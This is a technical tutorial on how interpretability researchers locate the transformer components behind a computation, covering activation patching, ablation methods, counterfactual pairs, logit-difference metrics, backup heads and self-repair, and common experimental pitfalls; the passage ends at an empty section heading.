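# Locating the Components That Carry a Computation in a Transformer

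## Transformers, counterfactual pairs and what "locating" means

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It takes text and returns a score for every word that could come next. It computes these scores through many layers of arithmetic on long lists of numbers, and its design doesn't show which part adds, recalls a capital city or keeps track of who gave what to whom. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how models do these things. An early step in most of its projects is localization, which means finding the internal parts that carry a given computation. Researchers change a part while the model runs and measure the effect on the output.

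### The parts of a transformer

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and adds information about the token's position. From then on every position has its own running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds to it twice, once from attention and once from a small network called an MLP:

$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attention}(x), \qquad x^{\text{next}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

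These equations leave out a rescaling step, as most interpretability papers do. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Layers "read" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "write" to it by adding their result, which stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Since the stream is a sum, an experimenter can remove or replace one term and then run the rest of the model. The later layers compute from the altered sum, so the change in the output includes the effects of their response.

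An MLP layer multiplies the vector at each position by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the layer's neurons. Because an MLP layer processes each position separately, it cannot move information from the word "Mary" to the end of the sentence. Attention heads do that, and every layer has several working in parallel. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

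For each position $i$, a head computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ from the residual stream, each with its own matrix. Its output at that position is

$$h_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O, \qquad A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The sum covers only position $i$ and the positions before it, because the model cannot use text that has not come yet, and the matrix $W_O$ translates the result back into the residual stream.

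A head computes its attention weights from queries and keys alone, then uses those weights to combine the value vectors. If a head at the last word of a sentence puts a weight of 0.9 on "Mary", its output is mostly the value vector from "Mary". That vector may contain the name, the fact that it is a name, its place in the sentence, or anything else that earlier layers have added there. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads and what it reads are separable, which is why some later experiments can replace only the keys or only the values.

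### Why models keep old keys and values

Language models generate text one token at a time, and computing each new token requires the keys and values of all the tokens before it. These don't change once the model has computed them, because no position depends on a later one, so the model stores them for each layer in the KV cache. With the cache, the computation per step grows in proportion to the length of the text. *Beyond Speedup* (2026) explains that without it, the computation per step grows with the square of the length. The cache takes up memory, however. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 136 kilobytes per token for a Google model with 4 billion parameters, so a conversation of 20 turns fills more than 100 megabytes.

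They also proved that, in layers with ordinary full attention, keys and values are fixed functions of the residual stream, so the model can recompute everything in the cache. Six models produced the same 30 tokens with and without the cache.

The cache is worth intervening on because attention is the only route by which one position receives anything from another, and it carries keys and values. Replacing the cached entries for one stretch of text changes what every later token receives from that stretch but leaves the current token's own vector unchanged. *SCIT* (Ding, Huang and Yang, 2026), a study of models that reason in hidden states instead of written words, therefore treats the cache and the current hidden state as separate objects and copies the hidden state only when an experiment calls for it.

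A "component" is any internal part of a transformer that a researcher can change, such as an attention head, an MLP layer, a neuron, or a stretch of cached keys and values.

### Counterfactual pairs and the logit difference

To find the components behind a behaviour, researchers need an input with a known right answer and a second input whose right answer differs for a known reason. The two inputs form a counterfactual pair. A common example input is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which should continue with "Mary". This sentence comes from a task called indirect object identification. Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced the task in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) and traced a circuit of attention heads for it in GPT-2 small.

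The names can change in several ways. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for localization methods, includes eight altered versions of every sentence. Here are four of these for the sentence above.

| Altered sentence | Right name | What differs from the original |
|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, **Mary** gave an apple to | John | the answer, and where in the sentence it stands |
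| When **John** and **Mary** went to the store, **Mary** gave an apple to | John | the answer, but not where it stands |
| When **John** and **Mary** went to the store, John gave an apple to | Mary | where the answer stands, but not the answer |
| When Mary and John went to the store, **Bob** gave an apple to | none | no name occurs twice, so nothing rules out Mary or John |

The names in the benchmark are all single tokens, so the positions in the two sentences line up and a state from one can be inserted at the same position in the other.

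Each version exposes different components. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that copying states between two runs can only reveal components that process the difference between the inputs. GPT-2 small must somehow represent that the next word is likely to be a name. Since this is true of all five sentences, the components responsible will be in nearly the same state each time, and swapping their states will have almost no effect. A researcher who forgot this might conclude that the model does not need them.

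To measure the effect of a change, most studies use the logit difference, the score of one answer minus the score of its rival:

$$\text{LD} = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John})$$

The logit difference is positive when the model prefers Mary and negative when it prefers John. If we always subtract John's logit from Mary's, a model that does the task well scores above zero on the original sentence and below zero on the first altered one, and changing a component can move the score along that scale. Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, Wang and colleagues found an average difference of 3.56 between the right and the wrong name in GPT-2 small, which preferred the right one 99.3 percent of the time. A logit difference is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so 3.56 means that the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name's probability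 averaged only 49 percent because other words also had some probability. The logit difference is useful because it doesn't change when a component raises both names' logits equally, so it screens out components that merely make a name more likely.

Using a counterfactual pair also narrows the question. Mueller and colleagues note that the counterfactual input and the metric both help define the task. If the altered sentence introduces a random name and the metric compares the right name against it, the task is to prefer the right name to a random one, which is easier than producing the right name.

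### Readable is not the same as used

Suppose a researcher suspects that one attention head is where GPT-2 small holds the answer "Mary". The evidence might be that the name can be read out of the head's state, or that changing the head changes the answer. Or the researcher could mean something stronger, that the head carries this particular computation, meaning that it holds the result of working out who received the apple and passes it on. These claims are easy to confuse, but experiments show that one can be true when another is false.

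Researchers usually read information out of a model with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a label from an internal vector. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a probe measures how predictable the label is. Finding out whether the model uses the information requires an intervention. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, demonstrated the difference with a vision transformer trained to count black shapes on a grid. In the final layers, probes recovered the total count from the vectors at the shapes' positions with over 90 percent accuracy, yet copying in those vectors from an image with a different count left the model's answer unchanged. In the middle layers, probes did much worse, but the same kind of copying changed an answer of 1 to 2, or 2 to 1. So a probe can do well where the information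 no longer affects the answer and poorly where it does. The experiment used one small model and artificial images, though the pattern held over 20 image pairs.

Language models show a milder version. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while it judged factual statements under an instruction to deceive. They broke its internal state into thousands of features and ranked them by how closely each lines up with a truth probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's True/False answer is to each. Only about 12 percent of the top features appeared in both rankings. Removing features from this overlap flipped between 13 and 27 percent of the answers, depending on how many were removed, against 6 percent for features that ranked high only on the probe measure and 1 percent for random ones. When they ranked the features on one half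 of the data and tested on the other, the gap narrowed to 12 against 8.5 percent, so the probe's features do affect the answers, but only weakly.

It is easy to make the same error with attention weights, because they show where a head reads and are easy to plot. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews experiments from 2019 in which researchers drastically altered the attention weights without changing the predictions.

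### Sufficiency and necessity

In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two inputs and copies internal states from one run, the source run, into the other, the recipient run. The researcher then measures the effect on the recipient run's output.

A component is sufficient if copying its output alone from the source run into the recipient run changes the model's answer to the correct one for the source. Suppose the recipient is the original sentence, whose answer is "Mary", and the source is the first altered sentence, whose answer is "John". If copying a single head's output makes the model answer "John", that head is sufficient. A component is necessary if damaging it stops the model from giving the answer it would otherwise give for the recipient, here "Mary".

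Neither property implies the other, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a toy example. If a later step needs both components, damaging either one ruins the answer, but copying only one has no effect. If either component is enough on its own, copying one works, but damaging one doesn't change the answer because the other makes up for it.

Showing that a component is both sufficient and necessary may not locate a computation. For example, the residual stream at the last position after the last layer is sufficient and necessary for every answer, because the model computes its logits from that vector alone. The result is informative when the component is small and the experiment can distinguish the computation in question from everything else in the component's state.

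*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows how important that last condition is. It identifies five attention heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that matter for adding and subtracting clock times. Switching them off cut the probability of the right answer to roughly 15 percent of its original value and did far less harm to other kinds of question. Probes could decode information about the task from heads chosen in this way. Restoring the leading head's own state at the prompt positions repaired 82 percent of the damage. By the usual standards, this head helps carry out time arithmetic.

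Quirke then copied the head's state from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. If the state carried "add", the model should have moved towards the sum. The sum's probability rose by a factor of about 3.4, but it rose by a factor of about 3.8 when the state came from another subtraction prompt. The head was passing on something broad about the prompt, and the first measurement alone would have looked like a success. Quirke ran the full set of controls on about 8 of 15 model-task combinations and found no head that cleanly transferred a computation. The head results are mostly point estimates without error bars, and they leave open whether other components carry what these heads do not. They do show that a component can be readable, necessary and repairable without carrying the operation that a researcher had in mind.

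### The choices in every experiment

Zhang and colleagues write the effect of an intervention as

$$\Delta F(o) = F(\text{do}(o \leftarrow \tilde{o})) - F(o)$$

Here $o$ is the internal object, $\tilde{o}$ is what the researcher puts in its place, and $F$ is a number computed from the output. The formula is short, but five decisions go into it:

- **Component.** It may be a whole layer's residual stream, one head, one neuron, or only the values in a stretch of cache.
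- **Position.** The same head can matter at the final "to" and be idle at "store".
- **Source input.** Any of the altered sentences in the table would do, and each asks about something different.
- **Replacement value.** Researchers can set the component to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its state in the source run. The first two are forms of ablation, which means removing a component's contribution.
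- **Output measure.** A logit difference registers small shifts. Quirke also requires the top answer to change before he counts a computation as transferred.

The number of possible altered runs grows quickly. The apple sentence has 14 tokens and GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which makes 2,016 pairs of head and position. Using the four altered sentences as sources brings the total to 8,064 runs for one sentence, not counting runs with a second replacement value or runs that alter neurons. Most methods therefore fix most of the choices and vary the rest. The simplest studies vary only the component. Ding and colleagues vary the stretch of cache, keys versus values, the current hidden state and the kind of source, and compare the results.

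## Ablating or patching one component at a time

In the simplest localization experiment, a researcher replaces the state of one component, runs the rest of the model as usual and records how much the logit difference changes. The researcher repeats this for every head or layer and compares the results. Which components appear important can depend on the replacement state.

### Removing a component

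Researchers ablate a component to see how the model performs without it. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros. For an attention head, this amounts to deleting the head, since heads add their output to the residual stream. Mean ablation replaces the output with the component's average output over many inputs, and resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on another input.

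The three methods can give different results. Suppose one number in a head's output is 11 when the answer is the first name in the sentence and 9 when it is the second, and later layers work properly only when they receive something near 10. Zero ablation replaces the number with 0, and the model may stop producing names at all. The researcher would then rate the head as very important for choosing between Mary and John, although only about a tenth of its output depends on that choice. Mean ablation inserts 10, which removes only the difference between the names. But the head never outputs exactly 10 on a real sentence, and an average over many inputs can be quite unlike anything later layers normally receive. Resample ablation inserts 9 or 11, both of which the head produces on real sentences. Half the time it inserts the original number, so researchers average over many draws or pick an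 input with the other answer.

All three test necessity, and a small drop in the logit difference may only mean that other components made up for the loss.

### Patching in both directions

Activation patching needs a clean input and a corrupted one. Let the clean input be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", and corrupt it by changing the second "John" to "Mary", so that the right answer becomes "John". The experiment has three steps, here with invented numbers for one head:

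1. Run the model on the clean sentence and save the head's output. The logit difference, Mary minus John, is 3.
2. Run it on the corrupted sentence. The logit difference is −1.
3. Run it on the corrupted sentence again, but overwrite the head's output with the saved one and let all later layers compute from there. The logit difference is now 2.

The recovery formula places the third result on a scale between the other two:

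$$R = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{2 - (-1)}{3 - (-1)} = 0.75$$

Patching in the head's clean state recovers three quarters of the gap. An R of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and an R of 1 means it restored the clean result. R falls below 0 when the patch pushes the model further from "Mary" and rises above 1 when it overshoots the clean result. The formula becomes unstable if the clean and corrupted runs barely differ. With a gap of 0.1 instead of 4, a shift of only 0.05 would give an R of 0.5.

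Copying a clean state into a corrupted run is called denoising. In noising, the researcher instead copies the head's state from the corrupted run into the clean run. Suppose this lowers the logit difference from 3 to 2. The formula gives 0.75 again, but the clean run started with a score of 1, so the patch has removed a quarter of the gap.

Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient and noising tests whether it is necessary, so the same head can score high in one direction and low in the other. Noising is a form of resample ablation in which the researcher deliberately picks the other input. Testing all the heads of GPT-2 small takes 144 patched runs for each pair of sentences. When there are too many components to patch one at a time, attribution patching estimates the effects from gradients.

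### Early uses: gender bias and facts

The idea comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for measuring how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate step. For example, if a drug causes headaches, patients may take aspirin, so some of the drug's effect on their health comes through the aspirin. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated neurons and attention heads as the intermediate steps between a model's input and its output.

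One study looked for the components that produce gender bias. After "The nurse said that", a model gave "she" a probability of 22.4 percent and "he" 3.1 percent, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. To measure how much of this change passes through one neuron, the study kept "nurse" in the input and set the neuron to the value it takes for "man". This is now called noising. For attention heads, the study used longer sentences, changed "she" to "he", and copied the attention weights from the changed sentence into the run on the original. Changing only 10 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small had as large an effect as changing all of them, and the first six of the ten were in layers 4 and 5. An untrained model showed no such concentration. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so the total for all 144 partly reflects heads cancelling each other.

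In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used denoising to find where a model recalls facts, a method they called causal tracing. They took 1,000 prompts, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", that GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) completes correctly. For the corrupted run, they added random noise to the vectors for the subject, here "The Space Needle", before the first layer. The noise was three times as large as the usual spread of these vectors, and it cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 percent. Then they restored one clean residual-stream vector at a time.

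Restoring vectors in the late layers at the last position had a strong effect, as expected. The new finding was a second group of vectors with a strong effect, in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. Restoring the layer 15 vector at that token recovered 8.7 of the 18.6 percentage points that the noise had removed from the right answer's probability, an R of 0.47. To separate attention from MLP layers, Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of one type at a time. At the subject's last token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6. When they restored low-layer vectors but kept the MLP outputs at that token corrupted, the vectors lost their effect. Keeping the attention outputs corrupted instead made no comparable difference. They concluded that middle MLP layers recall facts about a subject when the model processes its last token.

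The MLP figure comes from restoring ten neighbouring layers together, because restoring a single MLP output had almost no effect. It therefore supports a claim about a range of layers, not about any one layer. Some cases also differ from the average. For the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric", the decisive token was in "Mitsubishi", and restoring states at "Electric" did little.

To test their hypothesis, the same researchers changed the weights of one MLP layer to make the model give a new answer. This worked for 99.8 percent of the edited statements in one benchmark, but ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer worked for 99.6 percent, so the score provides little evidence about where the fact was stored. *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reports that the edits carry over much less well to symmetric and synonymous statements, which should also change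 if the layer held the fact itself.

### How the corruption changes the location

By 2023 researchers were patching with many different corruptions and metrics, but nobody had checked how much the choice mattered. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) ran the same denoising experiments in several ways. They compared Gaussian noise, the corruption used in causal tracing, with symmetric token replacement, which swaps the key words for similar ones with the same number of tokens. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in", which changes the right answer from "Paris" to "Rome".

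| Task | Model | What they patched | Noise compared with token replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | GPT-2 XL | MLP layers at the subject's last token | the peak in the middle layers is 2 to 5 times higher with noise |
| Indirect object identification | GPT-2 small | attention heads | some heads appear with only one of the two |
| Completing "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year | GPT-2 small | attention heads | mostly different heads, and scattered results with noise |
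| Completing the documentation of a Python function | a 4-layer model without MLPs | attention heads at each position | both find the same two main heads, and noise adds several others under some metrics |
| Adding and subtracting | GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters | MLP layers at the last token | the peak is up to 4 times sharper with token replacement |

With token replacement, the peak in the middle layers for facts barely stood out. The arithmetic results show that noise doesn't always exaggerate effects, though, and for multiplication the two corruptions gave nearly the same results. A researcher who had only the noise experiment would be far more confident that the middle layers matter for facts than one who had only token replacement, although Zhang and Nanda don't call the earlier results on facts an illusion.

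The clearest comparison is for indirect object identification, because Wang and colleagues had already identified the circuit by other methods. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" in 500 sentences and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. In the table below, 9.9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero.

| Corruption | Metric | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
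|---|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Token replacement | probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Token replacement | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

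(KL divergence measures how far all the output probabilities together lie from those of the clean run.)

The results agree for most of the heads, and all of them belong to the known circuit. But head 0.10 wrongly appears harmful with noise. On ordinary sentences it attends from the second "John" to the first and signals that the name has occurred twice, which helps the model answer "Mary". This attention pattern largely disappears under noise. The head is in the first layer, so it reads the noisy vector directly.

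Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into internal states that never occur in normal use, so that its mechanisms break down instead of processing different information. In clean runs, the name movers, the heads that copy the answer to the end of the sentence, put an average attention weight of 0.58 on the correct name. Token replacement kept this pattern but swapped the two names, while noise produced weights of 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the outputs of the heads that direct the name movers' attention away from the repeated name gave a recovery of 1.04 with token replacement but only 0.49 with noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and it comes from one task in one small model. Their hypothesis does explain both the wrong sign for head 0.10 and the weaker recovery.

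The results also depend on which token the researcher corrupts. Corrupting the second "John" revealed only one of the three name movers. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, most combinations of corruption and metric found all three, but none found the heads that steer them. It makes sense that different heads handle these two kinds of information, because exchanging the second "John" for "Mary" changes which of the two names is the answer, while putting in two new names changes the names themselves.

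### How the metric changes the location

In the worked example, R was 0.75 when measured in logits. If "Mary" and "John" shared all the probability between them, the probability of "Mary" would be 95 percent in the clean run, 27 percent in the corrupted run and 88 percent in the patched run. Measured in probabilities, R for the same patch would be about 0.9.

A more serious weakness of probability is that it can't fall far when it is already low, which is why head 11.10 is missing from one row of the table. After token replacement, the original answer had an average probability of 3 percent, so a harmful head could lower it by at most 3 points. Head 11.10 lowered it by 2.2 points, less than the detection threshold of about 2.7. In another test, Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, which lowered the original answer's probability to 0.05 percent. Measuring probability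 then revealed neither of the two harmful heads, while measuring the logit difference still revealed both.

The evidence that models recall facts at the subject's last token partly depends on the metric. With token replacement, Zhang and Nanda found that the MLP effects at the subject's last token added up to 4.3 times those at its middle tokens when they measured probability, but only 1.2 times when they measured logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.7 and 0.8, so the middle tokens had the larger total effect on logit difference.

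Restoring three, five or ten neighbouring MLP layers together produced peak effects 1.4 to 1.75 times as large as the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. The layers may have to work together to complete a step, or a block of clean layers may keep corrupted information out. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens where suitable words exist and using noise otherwise. They prefer the logit difference to probability and consider KL divergence reasonable. They advise patching single layers before several at once, and corrupting different tokens where the task allows. They tested only denoising, on models with up to 6 billion parameters.

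### Has the patch broken the model?

The logit difference compares only two words, so it can miss a patch that wrecks the output. Suppose a patch leaves "dog" with a probability of 0.001 percent and "cat" with 0.002 percent. The logit difference has moved in favour of "cat", so a researcher might report that the answer flipped, although the model would print some other word.

Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, guard against this with a label-mass check. They count an answer as flipped only if the two possible answers together still have a probability of at least 30 percent. With this check in place, inserting random vectors of realistic length flipped only about 2 percent of the answers.

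Their experiment is a good example of current practice. The models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B, read a rule such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", then eight examples and a new number. The researchers wanted to know where a model holds the result of the test (is the number greater than 5?) and where it holds the answer word. In an ordinary counterfactual pair, both change together. So they copied states into the base prompt from three different sources:

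| Prompt | Rule for numbers above 5 | Number | Is the condition true? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | dog, otherwise cat | 7 | yes | dog |
| New number | dog, otherwise cat | 3 | no | cat |
| Swapped rule | cat, otherwise dog | 7 | yes | cat |
| Both changed | cat, otherwise dog | 3 | no | dog |

If a layer holds the result of the test, copying its state from the "swapped rule" prompt changes nothing, because the condition is true in both prompts. Copying it from the "both changed" prompt would then turn "dog" into "cat", even though that prompt's own answer is "dog". If the layer instead holds the answer word, the first copy turns "dog" into "cat" and the second changes nothing.

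Thavarasa and Sukumar copied the whole residual-stream vector at the last token, one layer at a time. In Gemma-3-4B with English prompts, states from layers 20 to 22 followed the condition. At these layers, "both changed" flipped at least 97 percent of the answers and "swapped rule" flipped none. At layer 23, "both changed" flipped none and "swapped rule" flipped 99 percent. They repeated the experiment in six languages, and 17 of the 18 combinations of model and language met a criterion they had set in advance. Qwen3-8B in Tamil narrowly missed it.

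They dropped any combination in which the model got less than 85 percent of the base prompts right, and any item for which it got any of the four prompts wrong. Without these filters, a failed patch might only mean that the source run never contained the right answer. Patching at the number itself worked best in layers 14 and 15 and stopped working by layer 20, so the model apparently evaluates the condition at that position and then moves the result to the last token. Because the researchers replaced the entire vector, these results show at which depth each piece of information is present, but not which heads or MLP layers put it there.

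### Has the patch done what it should?

A mistake in the code can also produce a convincing result. Recovery usually varies a lot from layer to layer, so a flat line across all layers is a reason to suspect one. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, patched the residual streams of six models on simple word tasks. Recovery averaged only 0.10 to 0.30 over all layers and cases, but on easy tasks such as forming plurals it reached 1.0 at particular layers in most of the models.

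*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) reports a bug that produced invalid patching results. Marín added either a right or a wrong one-token answer to each of 300 questions, then copied the residual stream from the run with the right answer into the run with the wrong one, one layer at a time. In StableLM-2, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, recovery averaged about 1.0 at every layer, even the first, and 1.38 on one group of questions. Marín argued that a patch at the first layer cannot supply an answer that later layers have yet to compute, and that a valid recovery score cannot exceed 1. StableLM-2 stores its layers under a different name from the other models, which caused the code to match saved states to the wrong layers, so every layer received a state from near the end of the model. Marín excluded the model from the analysis.

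The R of 1.38 shows that the patch was faulty. The two runs differ only in their last token, so replacing that token's vector at the first layer is the same as replacing the wrong answer with the right one, and the model should then compute exactly what it computed in the other run. The same holds at every later layer, because all the earlier positions are identical in both runs. A correct patch would therefore give an R of exactly 1 at every layer, although R can exceed 1 in other experiments, as it did in Zhang and Nanda's test (1.04). Recovery as early as the first layer doesn't prove a fault, since a correct patch would produce it too.

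By the same reasoning, Marín's results for the other two models are doubtful, because recovery should have averaged 1 in those models as well. It averaged about 0 in LLaMA-2 13B and about 0.2 in Mistral 7B, which Marín takes as evidence that no single layer is decisive.

Two patches with known results would catch such errors before a full sweep. Copying a run's states back into that run should change nothing, and copying everything that differs between two runs should give an R of 1.

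## Why a single intervention can point to the wrong place

A correctly implemented patching experiment can still point to the wrong component. The size of an effect depends on the direction of the patch, how later layers respond, and whether the model could have reached the patched state by itself. Even a large, real effect may come from a component that only passes on another component's output.

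### The direction of the patch

A component can be necessary without being sufficient, or the reverse. Which of these a researcher sees depends on whether component C needs both of its inputs, A and B (an AND gate), or only one of them (an OR gate). In the table, all three are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run, only C affects the output, and the researcher patches A alone:

| Gate | Denoising: switch A on in the corrupted run | Noising: switch A off in the clean run |
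|---|---|---|
| AND | B is still off, so C stays off and nothing changes | C switches off and the model loses the answer |
| OR | C switches on and the answer returns | B is still on, so C stays on and nothing changes |

A feeds C in all four experiments, but two of them suggest that A is not involved. Heimersheim and Nanda note that both arrangements can occur in real transformers. A head that depends on an earlier head behaves like an AND gate, and a head with a backup behaves like an OR gate.

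An imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" illustrates the problem. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the score of "Prize" when it finds both words there. With random words as the corrupted input, noising shows that the head, the neuron and both word vectors are necessary, while denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head alone fails because the second word is still wrong. Restoring the neuron works because its clean state was computed from clean versions of everything before it.

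An automated search can make this omission permanent. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes a greedy search that denoises the inputs of an AND gate one at a time. Restoring A changes nothing, so the search discards A but leaves it in its clean state. Restoring B then recovers the answer, and the search reports B as the only input.

### Replacing a component or deleting it

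Patching and ablation can disagree even when the components don't interact at all. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proved this for an idealized model in which each component $i$ adds an amount $c_i(x)$ to a score, and the sign of the score decides between two answers:

$$s(x) = s_0(x) + \sum_i c_i(x)$$

Copying component $i$ from the source run, or deleting it, changes the recipient's score by

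$$\text{patch effect} = c_i(\text{source}) - c_i(\text{recipient}), \qquad \text{ablation effect} = -\,c_i(\text{recipient})$$

The patch effect depends on the contrast between the two runs, while the ablation effect depends only on the component's level in the recipient run, so either effect can be large when the other is small.

Suppose two components each add 1 to the score in the source run and −0.5 in the recipient run, and nothing else contributes, so the recipient's score is −1. Patching either component raises the score by 1.5, to 0.5, which flips the answer. Deleting either one raises it only to −0.5, so the answer stays the same. Each component would therefore seem decisive to a researcher who only patched and dispensable to one who only deleted. The opposite can also happen. If a component adds −3 on both inputs, patching it changes nothing, but deleting it raises a score of −1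 to 2.

Ablation here means deletion. Resample ablation with the source's state would measure the contrast, as patching does. Noising and denoising also shift the score by equal amounts in this additive model, so the asymmetry between them in AND and OR gates is a separate problem that appears only when components interact.

Khemais tested the theory on small transformers trained to look up values in a list of keys. A marker indicated whether the next token was the key itself or a coded version that the network had to decode first. In one network, copying the first MLP layer's output between inputs in the two formats gave a median recovery of 1.04 and changed the top answer 85 percent of the time. After Khemais edited the weights that produce this output, the network still answered 57 percent of the inputs in the affected format correctly. The two results differ in degree, since the edit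 did make about four in ten answers wrong.

In another of these networks, ablating one head made the network decode plain keys 93 percent of the time, while it still handled 96 percent of coded keys correctly. Ablating the MLP in the same layer as well made the network treat coded keys as plain 98 percent of the time, and it handled nearly all the plain keys correctly. From the first experiment alone, a researcher would conclude that the head keeps the network from decoding plain keys, and would not expect a larger ablation to stop the decoding.

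The additive model treats contributions as independent, but an MLP takes the output of the heads in its own layer as input, so removing a head also changes the MLP's output. Across 39 combinations of ablated components, the additive model's predictions got worse as this interaction grew, with a rank correlation of −0.83. Khemais found no reliable cutoff below which the interaction is safe to ignore.

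### Later layers make up for the damage

Wang and colleagues noticed that when they ablated the heads that copy the name in GPT-2 small, other heads started copying it instead. They suspected this came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a model. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout.

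"The Hydra Effect" compared two measures of a layer's importance on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. Researchers can calculate it without an intervention because the residual stream is a sum. The total effect is the change in that logit when researchers replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts and let the later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, which is surprising because removing a layer could also harm the later layers that depend on it.

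When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer. The late MLP layers, which normally push the top answer's logit down, also pushed it down less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the lost contribution explained 92 percent of the variance in the compensation, and almost all of the response came from the MLP layers.

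The effect also occurs when a single head is ablated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads in several model families on ordinary text from training datasets. They define self-repair as the part of the lost direct effect that doesn't show up in the output. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Ablating many of the heads in later layers led to some self-repair, but the amount varied enormously from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating the head raised the right token's logit.

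Some of this repair comes from rescaling rather than from a backup component. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the final vector by a number proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number, which increases the other components' direct effects on the logits. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as rough. Zero ablation can distort the length most. For one head in a model with 160 million parameters, zero ablation shortened the vector on every token they examined, while resample ablation shortened it on 91 percent of tokens.

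They also traced part of the repair to small groups of neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output and cancel less of it once the head is removed. In Llama-7B, a single neuron often made up for a tenth of what one head had contributed. The neurons involved changed from prompt to prompt, so a researcher can't switch off a fixed set of them in advance.

Direct contributions and patching effects can be almost unrelated. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) compared them in two reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training. The rank correlation between the two measures, averaged over about 695 pairs of answers per model, was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. Nadaf suggests that redundant pathways explain the mismatch.

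If later layers fully repair the loss of a head, the head is dispensable, but it may still produce the answer in a normal run. A researcher can't decide from an ablation score which of these facts to report. Rushing and Nanda point out that the problem is often manageable when finding circuits, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest. A head whose measured effect shrinks to 30 percent of its true size may still stand out. Components near the threshold for inclusion are more likely to be missed, and on some narrow tasks the repair may be complete.

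### States that the model never reaches by itself

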